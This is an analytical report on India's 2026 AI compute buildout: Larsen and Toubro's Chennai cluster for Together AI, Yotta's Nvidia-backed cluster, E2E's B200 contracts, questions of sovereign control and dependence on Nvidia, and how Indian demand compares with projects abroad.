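On 23 November Larsen and Toubro announced that LTN Compute would deploy "additional" B300s in Chennai for a company it described only as an inference infrastructure provider. Larsen and Toubro classed the order as "Large", which means it is worth between ₹2,500 crore and ₹5,000 crore, or about $260 million to $525 million. Business Standard's *L&T bags large order worth ₹5,000 crore to deploy AI cluster* (2026) used the top of that range in its headline.

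The 10,000-GPU cluster mentioned in November appears to be the same one as in August. Larsen and Toubro wrote that the additional GPUs were "part of a 10,000-GPU cluster", and Makhana Mornings took this to mean the cluster the company had already announced. The price supports that reading, because even ₹5,000 crore for a second 10,000 GPUs would be only $52,500 each, well below the price of the hardware. There would also be nowhere in Chennai to put them until the 52 MW building opened.

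The November order suggests that the August order for Together AI covered only part of the cluster, although Larsen and Toubro wrote in August as though it were building the whole cluster for Together AI. According to Makhana Mornings, Larsen and Toubro later described Together AI's share as a significant portion of the planned capacity. If the two orders together fill the 10,000-GPU cluster at the same price per GPU, the November order would cover about 1,400 to 3,300 GPUs and Together AI's the other 6,700 to 8,600, depending on where each order's value falls in its band.

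In that case the average value per GPU is higher than the August figures suggested. The two orders total ₹12,500 crore to ₹20,000 crore, or $131,000 to $210,000 for each of the 10,000 GPUs. Over five years that would be $3.00 to $4.79 an hour per GPU, well above a typical neocloud's costs. Larsen and Toubro did not publish the number of GPUs in the November order, so this calculation depends on the two orders filling the cluster exactly.

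It is unclear whether the unnamed customer is Together AI. Larsen and Toubro called the customer's platform "AI-native" in both announcements, and "additional" could mean more GPUs for the same company. But Larsen and Toubro had named Together AI in August and quoted its chief executive, so it would be odd to hide the name three months later. Makhana Mornings concluded that the announcement alone does not prove there is a second customer.

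The following list for Chennai counts each physical machine once. It omits the GPUs that E2E might sell on Vyoma's behalf because neither company said how many there would be, and those GPUs could be among the 10,000.

| GPUs | Operator | Customers | Latest known stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 B200s | E2E | Users of TIR | Live by 29 May 2026 | E2E Networks |
| 10,000 B300s | LTN Compute | Together AI and an unnamed company, possibly the same one | Customer contracts signed; commissioning due in January 2027 | Larsen and Toubro; Makhana Mornings |

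Larsen and Toubro has little time to commission the cluster in January. ESDS allowed more than three weeks between installing its B300s in Sydney and handing them over. On the same schedule, Larsen and Toubro would have to install all its servers by the first week of January. The November announcement did not include a service date for the new customer.

### E2E and the Together AI project

The Ken reported that E2E had been left out of the Together AI project. Larsen and Toubro's August announcement is consistent with this. The company assigned roles to Vyoma.AI, LTN Compute and Together AI but did not mention E2E, although it owned part of E2E and already housed E2E's GPUs in Chennai.

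Leaving E2E out made practical sense because including it would have meant paying another company for a service that Together AI did not need. E2E's main contribution to a shared project would be TIR, but Together AI has its own platform and customers. It needed a company to supply and run the machines, and Larsen and Toubro could do that through LTN Compute.

Larsen and Toubro also has a financial reason to do such deals itself. It owns all of Vyoma.AI but only about a fifth of E2E, so it keeps far more of the profit when LTN Compute signs the customer. The same is true of smaller customers. In the August announcement, LTN Compute's planned services included GPU rental, sovereign cloud platforms and managed AI platforms for governments and businesses. GPU rental is E2E's business, so LTN Compute, which has the same owner as E2E's data centre, could compete with E2E.

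The February memorandum could still be of value to E2E. Larsen and Toubro has little experience of selling GPU time by the hour to start-ups and researchers, while E2E does it every day. The two could divide the market, with LTN Compute taking customers who want thousands of GPUs for years and E2E taking those who want a few for weeks. But E2E would then miss the long contracts that make it easiest to borrow money for new chips.

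### "India's largest single-cluster AI infrastructure"

Larsen and Toubro announced in August that it had secured "India's largest single-cluster AI infrastructure". This was wrong if planned clusters count. Puri had announced a Yotta cluster of over 20,000 GPUs of the same type in February, on the same day that Larsen and Toubro's venture was announced. By August, Yotta's supplier had a deal for the hardware. Reliance's first fleet of GB300s, announced in June, was probably also larger than 10,000 GPUs, though Reliance did not say whether it was one cluster.

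Even the best defence of the claim, that "single" means one network, leaves Larsen and Toubro with a smaller network than Yotta. Larsen and Toubro could join all 10,000 of its B300s in one two-layer network. Yotta may build its cluster as two separate networks, but each would have 10,368 GPUs, 368 more than Larsen and Toubro's.

Larsen and Toubro could still be first to finish. In August neither company had any of these B300s running, and Yotta's supplier later expected to deliver them in blocks until the end of December. If Larsen and Toubro meets its January target and Yotta is running only one or two blocks of 5,000 by then, the Chennai cluster could be the largest operating B300 cluster in India for a few weeks or months.

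## Who will use the GPUs, and how far India controls them

In February, Nvidia and its partners called the new capacity "sovereign". By the end of November, the only companies named as taking large parts of it were Nvidia and Together AI, both American. Yotta has pledged about half of its cluster to the IndiaAI Mission, but the Mission does not have to rent it. The clearest binding commitment from an Indian customer is for E2E's cluster, which is about a twentieth the size of Yotta's.

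### Who has contracted for what

Larsen and Toubro expected the Chennai cluster to strengthen India's AI infrastructure "while backing global innovation", according to The Pioneer's *L&T wins mega order for India's largest AI cluster* (2026). Its chairman, S. N. Subrahmanyan, talked of making India a global hub. The company did not announce a share of the cluster for Indian users, although they can presumably rent from Together AI like anyone else.

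E2E's main customer is Indian but unnamed. Business Standard's *E2E Networks rises after signing Rs 1,000 crore AI infrastructure term sheet* (2026) reported a binding agreement with "a sovereign AI company based in India", worth about ₹1,000 crore and running until June 2029. The agreement covers the Blackwell capacity that E2E deployed in May and had been renting out by the hour. If the customer takes all 1,024 GPUs from September 2026, it will pay about ₹394 per GPU-hour, a fifth more than the B200 price in the IndiaAI scheme. At the scheme's price, the whole cluster would earn only ₹820 crore over that period, so the customer has probably taken nearly all of it, unless the "allied services" in the contract are expensive.

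On 28 November E2E announced a smaller order, worth ₹136 crore, from a foreign developer of AI models. The order runs for 36 months, according to Yadav in *E2E Networks Bags ₹136 Crore International Order*. At ₹323 per GPU-hour, it would pay for about 160 GPUs in constant use over that period.

| GPUs | Customer | What the parties have agreed | Reserved for Indian users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
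| Yotta: 20,736 B300s | Nvidia (American) | A four-year contract for about half | None announced in this half | Yotta |
| Yotta: the same cluster | IndiaAI Mission | Yotta's pledge; no commitment to rent | Over 10,000 | Yotta |
| Larsen and Toubro: 10,000 B300s | Together AI (American) | An order for much or all of the cluster | None announced | The Pioneer |
| Larsen and Toubro: the same cluster | Unnamed inference provider, nationality unknown | A multi-year order, GPU count unknown | None announced | Makhana Mornings |
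| E2E: 1,024 B200s | Unnamed Indian AI company | A binding term sheet until June 2029 | Probably nearly all | Business Standard |
| E2E: type and number unknown | Unnamed foreign model developer | A 36-month order | None | Yadav |

The three clusters have 31,760 GPUs in total. Indian users have a pledge or a contract for about 11,000 of them (35%), but the contract covers only about 3% of the total. The Indian share under contract could be as high as 14% if the unnamed customer in Chennai is Indian. Nvidia and Together AI would have 17,000 to 19,000 GPUs (54 to 60%) if Larsen and Toubro's two orders fill its cluster.

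### Six parts of control

VCCircle's *Yotta targets Jan-March 2027 IPO* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Yotta's sovereign cloud as infrastructure that keeps data inside the country. Sunil Gupta has set a stricter standard for critical work, telling Singh that "localisation alone is not enough" and that India must also control the computing infrastructure. The table divides that control into six parts.

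| Part of control | Yotta | Larsen and Toubro | E2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | Greater Noida | Chennai | Chennai |
| Who owns the building | Yotta | Larsen and Toubro, through Vyoma | Larsen and Toubro, through Vyoma |
| Who owns the GPUs | Probably Gorilla, based in London, for the first years | Probably LTN Compute | E2E |
| Who decides what runs on them | Nvidia for about half; the IndiaAI Mission for the GPUs it rents | Together AI and the unnamed customer | Mostly the unnamed Indian customer |
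| Whose software they need | Nvidia's, under Yotta's own cloud | Nvidia's, under Together AI's platform | Nvidia's, under E2E's platforms |
| Who can stop new supplies | Nvidia and the US government | Nvidia and the US government | Nvidia and the US government |

All the data will be stored in India, where Indian courts have authority over the company that runs the machines. But under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can demand data that an American company controls, even if it is stored abroad. That could affect customers of Nvidia's cloud in Greater Noida and of Together AI in Chennai. Gupta told Singh that Yotta's Indian business will remain a subsidiary of a US holding company after it lists in India, so whether the law also covers the data of Yotta's own customers may depend on how much access the parent has to it.

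Ownership of the GPUs matters most if something goes wrong. In September, Gupta told Reuters that Yotta was exploring deals in which partners would buy GPUs through special-purpose companies, share the income, and transfer the GPUs to Yotta after four or five years, VCCircle reported. If Yotta fell behind on its payments before then, a foreign owner or its lenders might be able to remove the GPUs. By the time Yotta owned them, Nvidia would have released several newer generations.

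A customer usually decides what to run on the GPUs it rents, within the law and the contract. The Indian government can choose which projects use the pledged half of Yotta's cluster without owning any of the GPUs. The Mission allocates GPU time to users such as Sarvam and IIT Bombay, Gupta told the news agency IANS, according to Lokmat Times (2026).

The government left the investment risk to private companies, a choice Gupta described in Outlook Business' *Yotta to Provide Over 9,000 GPUs in Support of India AI Mission*, and gave up some influence by doing so. A company carrying that risk will want to rent idle GPUs to other customers, and the government can hardly object if it isn't paying for them.

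Software makes the operators more dependent on Nvidia than their customers are. E2E's new service, Blaze, lets developers send requests to an AI model and pay for each token. Hart (2026) reports in *E2E Networks Launches Blaze AI Inference Service* that Blaze accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so a customer could switch to another provider by changing little more than an address and a model name. E2E would find it much harder to leave Nvidia, because it uses Nvidia's software to divide work among GPUs and Nvidia's hardware to keep customers separate. It also wrote its own low-level programs in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and would have to rewrite them for another company's chips.

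Yotta has more software of its own. Gupta says over 250 engineers develop its cloud from open-source components. For AI, though, Yotta is adding Nvidia's ready-to-run models and business software. Nvidia also says its Cloud Functions product helps Yotta's customers scale up their applications. Yotta could replace these products with open-source ones, but doing so would take time.

Nvidia can stop new chips from reaching India by allocating them elsewhere, and the US government can do so through export rules. An ordinary shortage can also delay deliveries. Nvidia said in July that it was shipping Vera Rubin in volume to Google, Microsoft and Oracle, Business Standard reported, while the first Indian buyers expected theirs in 2027. Chips already in India would keep working if supplies stopped, but operators could not add to or replace them.

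### Control and dependence

One argument for the deals is that Indian developers lacked "large scale GPU infrastructure", as Gupta told IANS. Yotta claims that its cluster reduces India's "structural dependence on offshore compute". This is true in a limited sense. A start-up that rents GPUs in Greater Noida instead of Virginia has an Indian supplier, which it can sue in an Indian court. It still depends on Nvidia, but it probably would have in Virginia too, since the big American clouds also rent out Nvidia's chips.

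One objection is that Nvidia and Together AI will use most of the new GPUs. When Singh asked how he would balance Indian and foreign users, Gupta said India should serve its own needs and export AI at the same time. He said Yotta had committed a total of 17,000 GPUs to the government, with another 40,000 to come within the financial year. The first figure is more reliable, because Yotta had not ordered enough chips to supply the other 40,000. Even the 17,000 are only promised as priority access, and Indian users get a firm right to them only when somebody signs a contract. The government's October proposal to buy five years of GPU time would create such contracts if it included Yotta's new cluster.

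The models already trained in India are stronger evidence of greater control. According to Computer Weekly, BharatGen intends its model for public services, agriculture and security, all areas in which a government may not want to depend on a foreign company's service. BharatGen trained the model with Nvidia's NeMo software, but the finished model is a file that nobody can take back from it, and engineers can adapt the model to run on other chips. The same applies to Nvidia's open Nemotron models once an Indian developer has downloaded them. Training a better successor would again require many GPUs, and for now those would have to come from Nvidia or a rival such as AMD, which is also American.

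Skills are harder to assess. *India's AI Infrastructure Bet Faces Its First Real Test*, by the American research and advisory firm Forrester, lists a shortage of people who can run Blackwell systems among India's obstacles. People would learn these skills by running large clusters in India. Gupta cites Bhashini, the government's language platform, which moved from one of the big clouds to Yotta's. He told Singh that the move proved India could run a sovereign system from end to end. It is good evidence that Yotta's engineers can take over an important government service, but "end to end" is too strong because the chips are imported. Some of the skills are also specific to Nvidia. Engineers who learn to cool a cluster or recover a failed training run can use that knowledge with any chip, but E2E's work in CUDA makes Nvidia's products more valuable.

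The argument that the deals deepen dependence rests on Nvidia's many roles. Nvidia sells Yotta the GPUs, specifies the network, provides the design Yotta follows, supplies software and models, and rents about half the cluster. If the two companies fell out, Yotta could lose its supplier and its largest customer at once. An Indian company that rented from several foreign clouds would at least have several suppliers to bargain with.

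In Business Today's *India's AI ambitions need more than data centres and GPUs* (2026), Jay Chandan named chip dependence as a key hurdle for India, along with high capital costs and limited power. His company profits from supplying Yotta's hardware, so he has no commercial reason to exaggerate the dependence.

Forrester advises Indian companies to settle portability and termination terms before they commit to a provider, so that securing reliable capacity does not lock them in. Those terms would help a bank leave Yotta, but Yotta would still need a second supplier to leave Nvidia. TCS's plan with AMD could create one, although it is still only a design. Yotta could also buy its next cluster from AMD, but the 95,000 GPUs in its next announced purchase are all Nvidia's.

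Yotta's February release presents American involvement favorably, describing the cluster as part of a supply chain spread across "trusted regions" and as a sign of closer ties between India and the United States. In the same release, Jensen Huang presented India's aim of sovereign AI as compatible with Nvidia's own expansion. The two are compatible as long as the governments get along, although India still pays for its dependence, mainly through Nvidia's high margins. In a serious dispute, India could lose access to the next generation of chips.

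On balance, the deals give India more control over computing while the installed chips remain useful, perhaps five years, but very little over what replaces them. The gain is clearest at E2E, where one Indian company owns the GPUs and another uses most of them. At Yotta, it depends on whether Indian users take up the pledged half. It is smallest in Chennai's larger cluster, where India gets the building, the jobs and the tax revenue, but an American company decides what much of the hardware does.

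### Can Indian users fill the capacity?

Yotta's leaders describe demand as almost unlimited. *Budget 2026 must scale IndiaAI Mission* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reports that Gupta called for a larger IndiaAI Mission in January 2026 to keep up with demand. Two months later only a fifth of the GPUs on the Mission's portal were in use. In August Yotta's chairman, Darshan Hiranandani, still said that demand was growing faster than the company could build, according to the Chinese news brief *AI需求远超供给 Yotta数据中心运营商加速推进IPO* (CFi.CN, 2026).

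Both can be true if the growth is mostly foreign. According to CFi.CN, Yotta expects the dollar share of its revenue to rise from 20% last year to 80% next year. Gupta told Reuters in September that global clients already made up 75 to 80% of Yotta's customer base. He may have been counting contracts for GPUs that were not yet running, since Nvidia's contract alone would change the share of foreign clients.

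This would be Yotta's second reversal. In December 2024, when most users of its H100s were foreign, Gupta told Grover that AI services for the Indian market would make Yotta less dependent on a few global clients. Within a year that had happened, though largely through contracts with the Mission.

If Nvidia's minimum of $250 million a year were Yotta's only dollar income, the 80% forecast would imply about $62 million a year from everything else. That is roughly what the pledged half of the new cluster would earn if customers rented it a fifth of the time at the B200 price. Some of the $62 million would also come from Yotta's older GPUs and other businesses in India, leaving even less for the pledged half. So if Yotta expects Indian users to fill that half, it must also expect several hundred million dollars a year more from abroad.

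Training alone is unlikely to use all the GPUs' capacity. Sarvam's six months of work on 4,096 H100s would take about 7.9 million GPU-hours on B300s. Ten thousand B300s provide 87.6 million GPU-hours a year, enough for 11 projects of that size. India has about a dozen organisations building models with Nvidia's help, but most of these models are much smaller than Sarvam's largest.

The rest would have to come mostly from running models for users. Sunil Gupta, co-founder, chief executive and managing director of Yotta Data Services, said in an interview that demand has already spread from training to large-scale inference, and that start-ups and research institutions are now important customers. According to the interview, India's new data protection rules have also increased demand in banking, health care and manufacturing.

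*Yotta and MarketsandMarkets Reveal India's AI Execution Gap* (2026) reports that 87% of Indian enterprises have moved past AI pilots and that infrastructure is the main barrier to going further. The figure is weak support because Yotta, which published it, sells infrastructure. A company can also move past a pilot by paying for a chatbot that runs in another country, without renting an Indian GPU.

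Forrester agrees that a lack of reliable computing held back Indian companies, but it doubts that their demand will grow fast enough to justify gigawatt-scale plans. It calls the risk of an infrastructure bubble "real". It expects companies to keep flexible work on the big international clouds and to use Indian sites mainly for regulated or sensitive work. Yotta and Larsen & Toubro would then get only part of a market whose growth is uncertain.

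E2E's results are the best evidence for the optimists. Its revenue from July to September was ₹223.8 crore, more than five times the figure a year earlier, and its net profit was ₹72.7 crore, Hart reports. Revenue rose by ₹67 crore from the previous quarter. Renting out all 1,024 B200s continuously at the scheme's price would bring in about ₹73 crore a quarter, so the new cluster was probably busy, although other GPUs may have contributed to the increase. E2E was also adding 5.4 MW of B300 servers, or roughly 1,900 to 2,700 GPUs.

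E2E's customers include universities and public programmes as well as AI companies, so Indian demand exists. But E2E needed one large customer to turn its B200 cluster into a long-term business, and Yotta would need about ten customers of that size to fill the pledged half of its own cluster.

### Do foreign customers crowd Indians out?

Nvidia's use of a GPU harms an Indian start-up only if the start-up wants that GPU and has no alternative. Most of the Mission's GPUs were idle in March, so Indian users were more likely to be waiting for approval or funding than for a GPU.

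The foreign contracts pay for machines that might not exist otherwise. Nvidia's contract also helps Yotta finance the Mission's half, and the same data centre, power supply and engineers will serve both halves. Larsen and Toubro announced a GPU count only once it had Together AI's order.

AM Intelligence, a company set up by the founders of the renewable energy producer Greenko, followed a similar path. It had already sold the first capacity at its planned Hyderabad site to an American customer when it announced a binding order for the chips, according to Free Press Journal's *Indian Firm AM Intelligence Places Order For 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin System*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Mahesh Kolli, Greenko's president, said customers worldwide were "hunting desperately" for computing, and argued that a delay of about 300 milliseconds between India and the United States was no longer much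 of an obstacle. His argument is reasonable for training or writing code, but a user would notice the delay in a spoken conversation.

If Indian demand outgrew the pledged GPUs in 2028, Nvidia would still have its half of Yotta's cluster until about 2030. Indian start-ups would then have to bid against American companies with far more money, and Yotta would have a strong incentive to order more chips for the customers who pay most. The government has so far leaned away from giving Indian users priority. Its likely new terms would encourage providers to sell idle capacity abroad, which makes sense now but would make it harder to enforce priority for Indian users later.

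Indian customers can also crowd each other out. Until September, small companies could rent E2E's B200s by the hour. The ₹1,000 crore agreement gives most or all of that cluster to a single Indian customer until mid-2029. Hart describes Blaze as running on the same 1,024 GPUs, so E2E must either have kept some out of the agreement or intend to move Blaze to the new B300s.

### The scale of other projects

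Several other projects announced in India in 2026 are similar in size, and one is much larger. Makhana Mornings' *STTGDC’s Noida opening puts the next stage of AI infrastructure in focus* (2026) describes a new 22 MW building where Neysa, the start-up Blackstone is investing in, plans to install up to 9,000 GPUs. That works out to 2.4 kilowatts per GPU for computing equipment, enough for B300s. Hart's *Liquid-Cooled AI Drives CoreWeave's 240MW India Push* (2026) reports that the American cloud company CoreWeave announced a 240 MW campus near Mumbai in October.

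For comparisons abroad, State of AI's *Compute Index* lists Blackwell clusters by owner. The table also includes xAI's much larger Colossus.

| Project | Size | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotta, Greater Noida | 20,736 B300s | Ordered; deliveries due by the end of 2026 | Yotta; Ryder |
| Larsen and Toubro, Chennai | 10,000 B300s | Customer orders signed; due January 2027 | The Pioneer; Makhana Mornings |
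| AM Intelligence, Hyderabad | About 9,000 Rubins | Ordered; delivery due in early 2027 | Free Press Journal |
| Neysa, Noida | Up to 9,000 GPUs | Building open; GPUs due to go live from early 2027 | Makhana Mornings |
| CoreWeave, Navi Mumbai | 240 MW | Announced; first phase due in mid-2028 | Hart |
| Deutsche Telekom, Munich | Up to 10,000 B200s | Listed without a stage | State of AI |
| Naver, South Korea | 4,000 B200s | Deployed | State of AI |
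| IREN | Over 50,000 B300s | Purchase agreements; deliveries through late 2026 | State of AI |
| xAI, Colossus | 200,000 GPUs, mostly of the H100's generation | Operating in March 2025 | Pilz and colleagues |

Yotta's cluster would be large by the standards of national projects in Germany or South Korea, but small next to those of the leading AI companies. At 16-bit precision, its 20,736 GPUs would match about 47,000 H100s, less than a quarter of Colossus's computing power in March 2025. Larsen and Toubro's 10,000 B300s in Chennai would be similar in number to the chips at xAI's smaller Atlanta site, but about twice as fast in total. Globaia's *datacenter buildout*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists 11,000 H100s and 1,448 older chips in Atlanta.

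The gap with the largest buyers is even wider. In August, Amazon announced that it would deploy another 2 million of Nvidia's high-end GPUs in 2027 and 2028, Business Standard reported. The three Indian clusters together total 1.6% of that number. Indian developers could train capable models for their own languages and industries with this many GPUs, but they would have far less computing power than the leading American AI companies.

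CoreWeave's 240 MW campus could also change who runs India's GPUs. AdaniConneX, a joint venture of the Adani Group, is providing the buildings, but the cloud would be run by CoreWeave, an American company in which Nvidia invested $2 billion in January 2026. At the power use estimated for Yotta's cluster, the campus would support 86,000 to 100,000 B300s, about three times as many GPUs as the three February partners plan in these clusters. It will probably hold fewer, because CoreWeave is designing it for Vera Rubin.
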